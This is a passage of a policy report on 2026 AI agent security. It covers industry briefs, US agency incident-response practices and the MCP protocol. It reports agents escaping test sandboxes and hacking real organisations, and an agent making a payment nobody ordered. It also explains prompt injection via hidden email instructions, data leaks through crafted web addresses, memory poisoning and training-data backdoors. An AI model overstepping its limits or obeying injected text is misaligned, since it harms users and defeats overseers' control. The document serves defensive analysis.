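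Most of the brief, which came out in May 2026, is about what companies should tell governments and when. The Forum distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and thinks people too often conflate them. Suppose a lab finds that an agent under test has used a password that nobody gave it. Explaining to other labs how the agent got the password is information sharing, which goes on all the time and in every direction. Sending an authority a formal notice of the event, if a law defines it as reportable, is incident reporting. Changing the password and cutting off the agent is incident response.

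The Forum therefore wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, with concrete thresholds, written with input from the companies that will have to report. It would leave most near-misses to voluntary channels. It also wants deadlines that allow time for analysis, and it doesn't want a company to have to report a problem just because it told other labs about it.

Some of these requests are sensible, because a regulator who receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one, and engineers talk less freely if every admission can lead to a fine. But the requests would reduce what companies have to tell the authorities, and the companies would help decide which events must be reported. The complaint about deadlines seems the weakest, because a law can require a brief notice immediately and a full analysis later.

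### The March letter to CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose computer security guidelines are a common reference for companies and agencies. CAISI published its request for information on 8 January 2026, with a deadline of 9 March. In February NIST made the request part of a larger programme. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the plans. NIST would hold technical meetings and write voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards. It would help remove obstacles to open protocols, which let agents from different companies work together. It would also research agent identity, secure interaction between agents and security evaluations. The stated aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

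NIST had chosen voluntary guidelines and industry-led standards by 17 February, the date of the programme page. The Forum replied almost three weeks later, so its letter can't have influenced that choice, though earlier contacts with companies might have.

In its letter, sent on the day of the deadline, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) named four security concerns. One was "rogue action", in which an agent does something unintended, harmful or against policy. The Forum described prompt injection as a core driver of this risk. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Nobody has a complete defence, because language models don't reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from other text.

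The second concern was the disclosure of sensitive data. An agent with access to a calendar, a customer database and a messaging service can leak private information in more ways than a program with access to only one of them. Prompt injection makes this worse because an attacker can tell the agent what to reveal.

The Forum used "integrity attacks" to mean attacks on the model itself, especially during training. An attacker who adds poisoned examples to the training data may plant a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular phrase appears in an ordinary input. An agent with such a flaw may delete files or move money, whereas a chatbot would produce bad text.

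The last concern, unsafe configuration, is more familiar from ordinary computer security. A company might deploy an agent without proper authentication, or connect it to systems its designers did not anticipate. Either mistake can allow a small manipulation to cause a large breach.

Attackers play a large part in all four. The Forum acknowledged that agents can behave unpredictably and that complex behaviour can emerge that nobody programmed. But the letter does not separately discuss an agent breaking its limits with no attacker involved, which happened that summer.

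The Forum then recommended research and guidance in five areas:

- how to grant agents access to tools, and how much access to give them
- how several agents can interact securely
- how to make agents more resistant to prompt injection, with tests in highly realistic environments
- how to make agents reliable enough for high-stakes uses
- how to evaluate agents with repeatable methods

These are requests for work more than proposals for rules. The letter has no minimum requirement, numerical threshold or draft definition that an agency could copy, so any influence it had is hard to trace. NIST had also announced work on evaluations and multi-agent interaction in February, before the letter arrived.

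Some of the vagueness probably comes from the need for six competitors to agree. Members can also speak for themselves, and Anthropic sent CAISI its own response on the same day. That response described how Anthropic vets outside tools, and three months later the Forum's June brief on shared industry practice cited it as a source for how developers do this.

### How the June brief would secure an agent

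The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) is longer and more practical than the letter. It treats agent security as a shared responsibility. Developers train the underlying model and work on defences against prompt injection. Deployers, the businesses that offer agents to users, control what the agent can reach and should monitor it. Tool suppliers also share responsibility, as do websites that deal with agents. Users decide how much access to grant.

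Dividing the work like this makes technical sense, because a model's developer can't know whether a customer will connect it to a holiday calendar or a payroll system. But the division also benefits the Forum's members, since it spreads the blame for a failure among many parties, most of whom had no part in writing the brief. The Forum doesn't say who should pay when several parties have each done slightly less than they should.

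The brief goes on to describe controls at each layer of an agent:

| Layer | What it does | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Reads text and decides what to do next | Training the model to rank its operator's instructions above text from strangers |
| **System** | Sets the boundary around the model | A sandbox (a closed environment), limits on files and network access, classifiers that look for attacks |
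| **Harness** | Runs the model through many steps and manages its memory | Monitoring, logs, labels that show which text came from outside |
| **Tools** | Let the agent act on other services | Directories of vetted tools, a trial in a sandbox before a tool touches real data |

Some of these controls are deterministic, meaning they always enforce the same rule. For example, an agent without network access can't send a file over the internet, whatever an attacker writes. Others are probabilistic, such as a classifier that looks for hidden instructions and catches many of them but misses some.

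The Forum advises against relying on detection alone, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose an attacker sends 200 malicious emails, each with an independent 1% chance of getting past a classifier. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A real attacker would also learn from each failure.

The Forum gives CaMeL as an example of a deterministic defence. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program in a restricted language, and a special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. If a user asks the agent to send some notes to a colleague, the program contains only that step. If the agent then reads an email containing "send them to this address instead", CaMeL treats that text as data and doesn't run it as a command.

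Prompt injection doesn't always take effect immediately. An agent with long-term memory may store a false statement and act on it weeks later, after the web page it came from has disappeared. The Forum calls this memory poisoning. It is one reason the harness matters. Every step the agent takes passes through the harness, so a monitor there can detect a pattern that no single message would reveal.

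### The email agent

The Forum's main example is an agent that manages a user's email. A stranger sends the user a message with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the stranger. When the agent reads the email to summarise it, it treats the hidden text as an instruction and follows it, and the user may never notice.

This attack works only if the agent can read untrusted content, access private data and communicate with the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025, and that October Meta turned it into a rule of thumb that an agent should have no more than two of the three abilities. The Forum suggests three ways to restrict the email agent, each of which requires the user to give something up.

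| Restriction | Why it stops the attack | What the user loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail only from trusted senders | The agent never sees the stranger's text | Help with mail from new customers | The attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
| Open only part of the inbox | The sensitive messages are out of reach | Searches across all mail | The attacker gets whatever the agent can still open |
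| Send mail only to approved recipients | The agent can't email the stranger | Automatic replies to new contacts | The data leaves by another route |

An agent that can't email strangers can still leak data if it can open web pages. An attacker could use the hidden text to direct the agent to an address on the attacker's website that ends with the contents of a private message. Requesting that page sends the message to the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers now stop agents from automatically opening any address that isn't already in a public index. Removing the third ability requires closing routes like this as well as email.

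Restricting an agent applies least privilege, the rule that a program or person should have only the access a task requires. The Forum is interested in an adaptive version, in which an agent gets a permission for one task and loses it as soon as the task ends. It admits that this fits badly with recurring jobs, since an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning would have to ask for permission again each time.

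The Forum recommends human oversight in which agents ask for confirmation before they do anything high-stakes or irreversible, but it worries that users will click through the requests and create an "illusion of oversight". Someone who has already approved fifty harmless actions will probably not read the next request carefully. If several agents work in parallel and influence each other, nobody can review every output. The Forum tentatively suggests letting routine steps run and involving a person only in consequential, sensitive or uncertain ones. Oversight then depends on correctly identifying the routine steps, and if another AI system does this, someone has to check that system too.

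The June brief also departed from the March letter by calling the risk of "misaligned agent actions" the chief new security challenge. The Forum wrote that such actions could come from an attacker, but also from bad instructions or from small errors that add up over many steps. It said its advice might help prevent accidents as well as attacks, but the brief still focused on attacks and on agents that companies had already put to ordinary use.

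### The incidents of summer 2026

The summer's incidents happened in the labs' own tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. All four named companies belong to the Forum. Many researchers at frontier companies thought it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes had occurred. Such a wide range suggests that the companies weren't watching closely enough to count the escapes.

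A test of this kind can be riskier than ordinary use. Evaluators want to find the limits of a model's abilities, so they may remove some of its safeguards and give it a long, difficult task with little supervision. If the task is to break into a simulated network that isn't fully isolated, a capable agent may reach a real network.

People disagree about what the escapes show. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reported in September that experts thought established cybersecurity and policy measures could largely control the risks. Cybersecurity experts told Johnson that the test environments had lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. On that view, the labs had neglected ordinary precautions. The Forum had argued in March that traditional security was necessary but not sufficient, because the model and its harness fail in ways that older methods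 weren't designed for. Both views can be true, since a strict limit on network access might have stopped many of the escapes, but it wouldn't explain why an agent had tried to leave, and some useful agents need the network.

Aalok Mehta argued in *Out of Bounds*, an August 2026 commentary for CSIS, that the break-in at Hugging Face had exposed deep flaws in the security of frontier labs and in US oversight of AI.

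### The October practices

On 16 October, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the government's term for all AI under an executive order of 29 September, and it doesn't imply superhuman ability. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) adds that the guidance especially concerns models that are not yet on the market and models with reduced safeguards.

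The practices follow an incident from beginning to end:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| **Prepare** | 1. Design technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| **Detect** | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors. |
| **Respond** | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence. 6. Limit the harm and stop whatever the agent should not be doing. |
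| **Recover** | 7. Check that containment works, and improve it, before the agent resumes. |
| **Report** | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected. 9. Notify government. 10. Inform the public. |

The agencies recommend that labs limit an agent's access to what its task requires and, where possible, let it connect only to addresses on a strict list. Where they can, labs should run tests on infrastructure that they use once and then discard, so that an agent has fewer places to leave something behind. They should look for any channel through which an agent could copy its own model weights, and assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The agencies also want both people and AI systems to attack these controls before a lab relies on them.

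That advice conflicts with how labs work. Johnson reported that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because the tests produce more data than people can read. The agencies also want senior executives to be told the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. They recommend independent auditors as well. Critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI already rely too heavily on a few small non-profits, including METR, when they could hire established security firms.

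At the centre of the document is a definition. An SI control incident is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether on the task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. Four cases show how this works:

- A lab asks an agent to solve a puzzle inside a sandbox. The agent finds a flaw in the sandbox and uses it to get into another company's server. This is a control incident, and the agent has also caused a cybersecurity incident.
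- An agent with access to a bank account makes a payment that nobody authorised. This is a control incident even if no computer system suffered a breach.
- An agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends files to an attacker. This is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies treat prompt injection as a form of instruction, so they don't count it as the primary cause of a control incident.
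- A lab discovers that an agent had a clear path out of its sandbox and was likely to take it, but hadn't. This is a near-miss.

The Forum's email example therefore falls outside the definition, although the agent clearly acts against its user's wishes. The agencies' distinction is logical, but it may be hard to apply during an emergency. When an agent starts sending files to an unknown address, the people on duty may not know for hours whether hidden text caused it, and they need to stop the agent either way. The NSA (2026) itself didn't keep strictly to the distinction. Its press release defines a control incident as a significant action by an agent with real-world impact "outside of the user's intent", which would seem to include the email attack.

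The definition is much broader than those in the state laws on frontier models, because it sets no minimum level of harm and applies even if nobody outside the company is affected. It would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But the practices are voluntary, so a company that ignores them pays no fine.

### Where the two sets of advice agree and differ

The Forum and the agencies both want limited access, sandboxes, monitoring and tests by simulated attackers. They differ more in how they understand the danger. The Forum's four concerns from March look rather different in the agencies' hands:

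| Concern | Forum, March 2026 | Agencies, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rogue action** | Prompt injection is a core driver | A control incident, provided that nobody instructed the agent |
| **Data disclosure** | Broad access and prompt injection expose private data | A possible result of a control incident, according to the NSA |
| **Integrity attacks** | Poisoned data can plant hidden behaviour | An action that results from an intentional backdoor counts as instructed |
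| **Unsafe configuration** | Gaps turn a local manipulation into a wider breach | Gaps that the agent itself will find and use |

In the Forum's letter, then, a badly configured system mainly lets an attacker in. In the October practices, it mainly lets the agent out.

They differ partly because the Forum was answering a question about agent security in general, while the agencies were writing about incidents in training and evaluation. Security teams already have plenty of guidance on outside attacks, so the agencies had good reason to concentrate on what was new. Their definition doesn't show that they consider prompt injection unimportant or that the Forum was wrong.

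The choice of subject still matters. The idea of shared responsibility appears throughout the June brief, but it hardly applies to a lab's own test, where one company develops the model, runs the agent and sets its task. The agencies' advice is mainly for companies like the Forum's members, while much of the June brief is advice for the members' customers.

The agencies also ask for outside auditors for agents and public disclosure of incidents, neither of which the Forum recommended in its three texts from 2026. The Forum discusses reports to government mainly to argue that mandatory ones should be narrow. The October document defines incidents broadly and includes near-misses. But it is voluntary, so it doesn't create the broad legal duty that the Forum had warned against, and the Forum itself had recommended voluntary channels for near-misses.

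### Whether the Forum's advice made a difference

The shared advice on limited access is poor evidence of influence. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT, set out the principle of least privilege, that programs and users should have only the access they need, in 1975. Eight of the ten technical controls under the agencies' first practice carry the code of an item in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide unconnected to the Forum. The Frontier Model Forum cites the same framework in its June brief and calls it still relevant to the infrastructure around agents. When both texts recommend sandboxes and limits on access, they largely repeat older government advice.

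Other groups were working on the problem too. The Forum refers to guidance on agents from the Cloud Security Alliance, the Coalition for Secure AI and OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws. OWASP's list for agents came out in December 2025, before CAISI made its request. That request was open to the public, so any idea in the Forum's letter could also have reached CAISI from another source.

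The structure of the October practices may reflect the Forum's work, but the evidence is weak. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework treats reporting as part of the response to an incident. The October practices make it a separate stage, which is close to the distinction the Forum drew in a brief published on 12 May, two days before NIST held a workshop on incident management. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) records that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part. The Forum may have timed its brief for that audience, although the brief doesn't mention the workshop. But anyone who wanted separate practices on victims, government and the public might have given reporting its own heading, and laws in California, New York and the EU already treated it as a distinct duty.

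The summer's incidents explain the October document better than the Forum's work does. The document came about three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, while all three of the Forum's texts came before it. The agencies concentrated on training and evaluation, where the escapes had happened, and asked for the controls and monitoring that experts had found lacking. They also told labs to set up a way for affected outsiders to report an incident, which nothing in the Forum's letter would have led them to do. A company needs such a channel if it finds a stranger's agent on its servers.

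The incidents are only part of the explanation, though. NIST traces its workshop to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the participants discussed harm from unintended actions as well as attacks, so officials were already working on AI incidents, including those with no attacker, before the summer began. Without the escapes, NIST would probably still have produced some guidance on incidents, but it might have done so later and would have had less reason to concentrate on the labs' own tests.

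The Forum had also begun to change its mind before the summer, as the passage on misaligned actions in its June brief shows. Although an official could have found that passage useful, the brief and the October practices share no unusual wording on the point, and the same issue had come up at the workshop three weeks before the brief appeared.

Companies may have had more influence through their knowledge of incidents than through their policy proposals. A lab that has lost control of an agent holds the logs, so officials who want to understand the escape depend heavily on its account. This influence is hard to see in a published text. Companies also don't need the Forum to exert it, because each can talk to the government about its own incident.

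The agencies have not yet settled the important question of how to grade incidents. For now they tell each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, much as the state laws let each developer write its own safety framework, and they list severity scores as an area for future work. In November, NIST also listed updating its general incident response guidelines as a future task. The Forum already wants concrete thresholds and a clear boundary between reportable incidents and lesser events. A common scale that drew the boundary where the Forum wants it would be better evidence of the Forum's influence than anything in the October practices.

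## The Agentic AI Foundation and shared technical standards for agents

Competing companies can also influence regulation through the software their agents run on. In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block gave three software projects to a new body, the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts widely used open-source software, set up the new body as a neutral home for the projects. Two months later, NIST listed one of them, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), among the standards it was considering for a project on agent identity. This listing is clearer evidence of the influence of industry work than anything in the October practices on incidents.

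### The foundation and its three projects

MCP is a common way to connect AI models to outside services such as calendars, email and files (Privacy Guides, *The Linux Foundation Announces Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). Anthropic built it for its own teams and released it publicly in November 2024. Without a shared protocol, ten AI apps and fifty services could need 500 separate connectors, one for each pair, instead of the 60 implementations needed if each app and service supports the same protocol. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer a service's functions to agents, within a year of the release. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol by then, although their makers compete with Anthropic.

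AGENTS.md, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a much simpler text file that programmers put in a software project to give coding agents instructions, such as which tests to run before changing anything. More than 60,000 open-source projects and agent tools had adopted it by December. The file can make agents more predictable, but it can't enforce its instructions, which an agent may misread or fail to follow.

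Block contributed goose, which is more a working agent than a standard. It runs on the user's own computer and connects to other tools through MCP. Of the three projects, MCP matters most to regulators because it governs how an agent gets access to other people's systems.

The foundation has several membership tiers. Its eight founding platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five of these are also among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The sixth, Meta, was not a founding member in any tier. Unlike the Forum, the foundation also admits companies that only use agents. It had nearly 150 members in February 2026 and 190 in May, when the new members included government agencies and national laboratories, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). By August it had 247,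 according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

A Governing Board sets the foundation's direction, and a Technical Committee reviews projects that want to join. Platinum members hold seats on the board, according to *What Is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)?*, a guide from the software vendor Credal. The board's chair, David Nalley of Amazon Web Services, wrote in a foundation post in February that members were still discussing which decisions belonged to the board and which to the committee. The formal rules for changing MCP, goose and AGENTS.md were also still to come. Manik Surtani, who was Block's head of open source at the launch, is now the foundation's chief technology officer. He is responsible for its standards and protocols and helps decide which projects join. Credal reports that Agent2Agent, a Google protocol that lets agents communicate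 with each other, joined the foundation in August 2026.

### How an agent reads a calendar and sends an email

Suppose Ana asks an agent to find a free hour on Thursday and email her colleague Ben to suggest a meeting. Her calendar company and her email company each run an MCP server. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. Ana's AI app connects to both servers and asks what they can do. The calendar server sends back a list of tools, each with a short description and the inputs it needs. One tool lists the events on a given date. The email server offers a tool that sends a message to a given address. The app passes these descriptions to the model.
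2. The app needs permission, so it opens the calendar company's login page. Ana signs in, sees what the app wants to do and clicks "Allow". The company issues an access token, a string of characters that works like a hotel key card: it opens certain doors until it expires, and the app never learns Ana's password. She then does the same for her email.
3. The model decides that it needs Thursday's events and writes a request for the calendar tool. The app sends the request to the server together with the token.
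4. The server checks the token and returns the events. The app adds them to the text in front of the model, which finds that Ana is free at two o'clock.
5. The model drafts a message to Ben and requests the email tool. A cautious app shows Ana the draft and waits for her approval, while a less cautious one sends it immediately. The email server sends the message and returns a confirmation.

Afterwards, the calendar company's log might show that someone with a valid token read Thursday's events, and the email company's log might show that a message was sent from Ana's account. Neither company has to record whether Ana or the model chose the words, or whether Ana saw them before the email was sent. The app may have a record of the whole exchange, but MCP doesn't require its developer to keep one. If a calendar entry contained hidden instructions that changed the email, an investigator would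 probably have to combine records from three companies to find out.

The permission step predates AI agents and suits them poorly. Canonical's *The state of Auth in MCP and Agentic AI*, a set of slides from the company behind Ubuntu Linux, notes that OAuth, the standard behind the "Allow" button, assumes a person is using a browser. With an agent, a model often chooses the action, and the request may pass through several programs before it reaches the service. The Coalition for Secure AI's *After RSAC 2026 the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking* adds that most deployments have no record of how authority passed from one program to the next.

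A regulator who looked at Ana's email would care about four matters, and in each of them MCP settles less than a person might expect:

| | What MCP offers | What the implementer decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | A way to present a token that authorises access | Whether the agent has an identity of its own or appears to be Ana |
| **Consent** | A login and approval step, through OAuth | How much one click allows, and whether Ana approves each email |
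| **Records** | A standard format for requests and results | Who keeps them, for how long, and whether anyone can alter them |
| **Revocation** | Tokens that can expire or that the issuer can cancel | How long a token lasts, and who cancels it when Ana changes jobs |

The version of MCP that was current when the foundation began makes authorisation optional. It recommends that apps log their use of tools and let a person refuse a request. A developer who has a reason to skip a recommendation can do so and still comply with the specification.

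If Ana's token lasts 30 days and nobody cancels it when she leaves her employer, the agent could keep reading her work calendar for a month. Poor records also make it hard to decide who is liable. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an industry group called the Better Identity Coalition told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct what an agent did and distinguish it from what the person intended.

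### How a private protocol can enter public rules

A protocol can affect regulation without a legislative vote. Officials may first cite it in guidance because companies already use it. Buyers then ask suppliers to follow the guidance, since this is easier than writing their own requirements. Eventually someone drafts a rule that assumes the protocol's design.

For example, NIST might publish a guide in which a company's agents connect to its databases through MCP and OAuth. A bank could copy this arrangement into its contracts, and the bank's supervisor could come to expect it. A later rule might then require banks to "cancel an agent's access token within one hour". The rule wouldn't mention MCP, but it would only make sense for agents that use tokens. A supplier whose agents didn't use them would have to persuade the supervisor that its method was just as good.

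The law firm Pillsbury (2026) tells clients that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but "frequently influence supervisory expectations, procurement standards and industry best practices", especially in finance. It therefore advises companies to comment early. The Agentic AI Foundation similarly tells prospective members that they can "directly shape emerging standards". A company that belongs to the foundation and also comments to NIST can influence both the protocol and the guidance that cites it.

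### What NIST took from the protocols

NIST gave agent protocols official support in February 2026, when it made "community-led protocols" one of the three parts of its AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST, the National Science Foundation contributes to this part by investing in open-source projects that include agent protocols. NIST doesn't name any protocol on the programme page. The announcement came two months after the foundation's launch, which is consistent with a link between the two, and a government agency can probably support a protocol more easily once a neutral body hosts it. But "community-led" and "open" are common terms in software, so NIST's use of them is weak evidence of a link.

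The concept paper on agent identity is better evidence. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed that a NIST cybersecurity centre should show businesses how to identify agents and control their access. One of the possible uses they describe is an agent that manages calendars. They list six standards, or families of standards, that the project might use:

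| Standard | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **MCP** | Connects agents to tools and data | Anthropic, 2024 |
| **OAuth 2.0 and 2.1** | Grants limited access without sharing a password | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), 2012 for version 2.0 |
| **OpenID Connect** | Confirms who has logged in | OpenID Foundation, 2014 |
| **SPIFFE/SPIRE** | Gives running programs identities that others can verify | Cloud software developers, late 2010s |
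| **SCIM** | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | IETF, 2015 for the current version |
| **NGAC** | Decides access from attributes of users and data | A US standards committee, drawing on NIST's own research, 2013 |

MCP is the only one of the six designed for AI. The other five come from older work on identity, and MCP itself relies on OAuth and OpenID Connect. The paper doesn't mention AGENTS.md or goose.

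Industry also influenced the older standards. Engineers from Google and Microsoft, for example, helped write OpenID Connect more than ten years ago. But they wrote it to let people log in to websites, so its inclusion on the list is weak evidence of what AI companies wanted from NIST in 2026.

MCP's influence is easy to establish by the tests used for the earlier cases, since NIST names the protocol, describes how it works and asks companies how much support they see for it. The influence of joint work is harder to show, because Anthropic wrote MCP alone and its competitors adopted it before the foundation existed. NIST would probably have listed MCP in February 2026 even if Anthropic had kept control, because a guide to agents that left out such a popular protocol would have been of little use to businesses. The competitors' separate decisions to adopt MCP therefore seem to have mattered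 more than the foundation they later formed.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST drew on public comments for a 27 August blog post, *Back to the Future*, which argues that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents. People share their own passwords with agents. Developers leave long-lasting keys in unprotected files. Agents get far more access than they need, or run under a user's local account, so nobody can tell the agent from the user. This last problem would arise with a local agent such as goose if its owner ran it under their own account.

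For nearly all of these problems, NIST recommends established identity standards or extensions of them. Two of the extensions come from the IETF. One makes a stolen token useless without a matching secret key. The other allows much narrower permissions, so that Ana could allow one email to Ben without allowing every email to anyone. The August post also calls for agents to have their own identities, bound to the person or system that operates them.

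MCP comes up only in connection with a feature called elicitation, which can prompt the user for more information partway through a task. In Ana's case, the question might be which of two calendars to check. NIST warns that an agent could use the same feature to ask for her password and then impersonate her. It acknowledges that standards may not exist for this problem and notes MCP's own warning against requesting sensitive information this way. Having found no official standard, a federal agency cited a private protocol's own rule as an emerging best practice, which is a small example of how such a protocol gains public authority.

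Other similarities are weaker evidence. NIST shares the Frontier Model Forum's worry that users will click through approval requests. But it compares this to a known attack in which criminals keep sending a user login requests until the user approves one, so officials could have thought of it without the Forum. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose founders include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had called for agents to be "first-class identities" before NIST called them "first-class entities". But programmers use "first-class" for many things, and the concept paper had already asked how to identify agents.

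On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) moved the series from common mistakes to design principles. The term in its title may have come from IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft that is not yet a standard. In July, the draft had defined an "Agent Identity Management System" as the set of functions that establish an agent's identity and permissions. The draft came first, and the term is less common than "least privilege" or "open protocol", so borrowing is plausible. But "identity management system" is an old phrase, and two groups could easily have added "agent" to it independently. The draft also calls for developers to build on OAuth and SPIFFE, so even if NIST did borrow the term, it came from a document that takes the older approach to identity.

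Some companies want the newer protocols to have a larger role. Microsoft calls MCP, Agent2Agent, OAuth and SPIFFE "the backbone of agentic identity". NIST's concept paper includes the two older standards, OAuth and SPIFFE, but of the newer two it includes only MCP. NIST has so far treated MCP as something that identity standards must work with, and has left identifying agents to the older standards.

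### Whether shared protocols serve the public

Supporters' main argument for shared protocols is that products from different companies can work together. A small company with a calendar service can write one MCP server and reach users of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Customers can also change AI supplier without rebuilding every connection. An open protocol makes it easier for new companies to enter the market, which partly answers the worry that large labs use regulation to keep out competitors.

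Critics can reply that the large companies still choose the defaults. MCP is open source, so anyone may copy it and write a version with stricter rules on consent, but that version would have few users if it didn't work with the most popular AI apps. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI make those apps and are also platinum members of the foundation. Its 247 members include many smaller companies, which can take part in the technical work but can't easily make a change succeed if the main AI developers refuse to adopt it.

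Large companies may still choose well, because they have to answer to business customers who want secure agents. Bloomberg, a platinum member, has said it wants MCP to meet the requirements of regulated financial firms. Someone like Ben, who receives an email without knowing that an agent wrote it, is less well represented because he is neither a member nor a customer.

Shared protocols also let engineers fix a flaw in one place. If someone finds a weakness in how MCP handles tokens, its maintainers can correct the specification once instead of asking hundreds of companies to repair separate designs. But the same weakness may exist in thousands of servers, and the correction protects only those whose operators install it.

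The stronger objection is that many flaws are in how developers implement the protocol, and even a perfectly written protocol won't help if they don't follow it. The Coalition for Secure AI says the most common mistake it sees in live MCP systems is passing a user's token along to another service. Suppose the email server in Ana's example forwards her token to a separate address book. The address book can't distinguish a request from Ana's app from one sent by another program that obtained the token, and a thief who steals the token there may be able to use it elsewhere. The email server should instead get a new, narrower token for that step.

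The foundation could respond by turning more of MCP's recommendations into requirements and testing whether products meet them. That would help, but it would also make MCP more complicated, and developers adopted it partly for its simplicity. A government could instead put duties on the businesses that run agents, such as keeping records of every action and cancelling access promptly, and let them choose the technology. MCP would then make compliance cheaper, while the government would set the requirements.

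NIST seems to be moving in a similar direction, though without legal force. It plans to publish a practice guide based on commercially available technology, and in September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. It also wants the identity project to give feedback to the groups that write agent standards, so the government could influence the protocols in turn. For now, the project covers only agents that businesses use on their own systems and excludes those from untrusted outside sources. NIST acknowledges that the consumer case is harder, because a shop or a bank may not be able to tell that its customer is an agent.

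## Joint policy events in 2026: Delhi, Singapore and Évian

In 2026, people from rival AI companies also worked on policy in person, meeting officials at a panel on AI agents in New Delhi, a scientific meeting in Singapore and a lunch with the G7 leaders in the French town of Évian. The Singapore meeting produced by far the most detailed text on agents. The Évian lunch had the most powerful participants but was the least documented.

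| | New Delhi, 20 February | Singapore, 18–19 May | Évian, 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Organiser** | Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association | Singapore's government, with Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute | France, as host of the G7 summit |
| **Frontier AI companies** | Google | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Chinese developers | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and smaller developers such as Mistral |
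| **Public record** | Transcript | Long report | Press briefings and leaks |

It is less clear who paid for the Delhi panel. ITI gets most of its money from members' fees, so technology companies probably paid at least indirectly.

### The panel in New Delhi

ITI held its panel during the India AI Impact Summit. Speakers from Google, Adobe, Cloudflare, Mastercard, NetApp, Palo Alto Networks, Salesforce and Synopsys took part, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the panel represented the wider technology industry more than the leading labs. ITI's president, Jason Oxman, said that the industry prefers voluntary standards to government regulation, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026).

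CAISI's acting director, Austin Mayron, called the centre "the front door for industry to the United States government". Mayron said that officials in Washington have only "a narrow slice of the world" and don't know what the problem is until they talk to the people closest to it. For example, a hospital may hesitate to buy an AI agent because it can't tell whether the agent handles patients' data lawfully. CAISI could develop a test to determine this.

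Caroline Louveaux of Mastercard made the most concrete proposals on agents. She proposed that someone verify an agent is legitimate before it pays for anything, that merchants and agents never see the customer's card number, that there be proof of what the customer authorised, and that there be records that can settle a dispute. To explain the need for proof of authorisation, Louveaux described a test in which an employee asked an agent whether it could buy sushi. The agent took the question as an order and paid with the card details on file. A filter for prompt injection would not have caught this, because there was no attacker.

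Google's Ellie Sakhaee wanted human oversight to loosen as agents become more reliable, from approval of every step to general supervision. She compared this to US drone rules, which are moving away from requiring pilots to keep their aircraft in sight. She also urged governments to regulate harmful uses of agents rather than the underlying models, because models may change before a rule takes effect. This concern is reasonable, but her approach would also shift duties from developers like Google to the businesses that use their models. California and New York took the opposite approach in their frontier AI laws.

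The panel produced no joint text. It can't have caused the steps Mayron described, because CAISI's request for information, its agent standards initiative and NIST's paper on agent identity were already public. Mastercard's "know your agent" principle was therefore not the source of the identity work. Mayron invited companies to respond to the request and to attend listening sessions planned for April on health care, education and finance, so the panel probably did more to recruit contributors than to change CAISI's plans.

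Cloudflare's Carly Ramsey, who is based in Singapore, asked whether the country's new framework for agents would be compatible with whatever NIST produced. Participants at the Singapore meeting discussed much the same question three months later.

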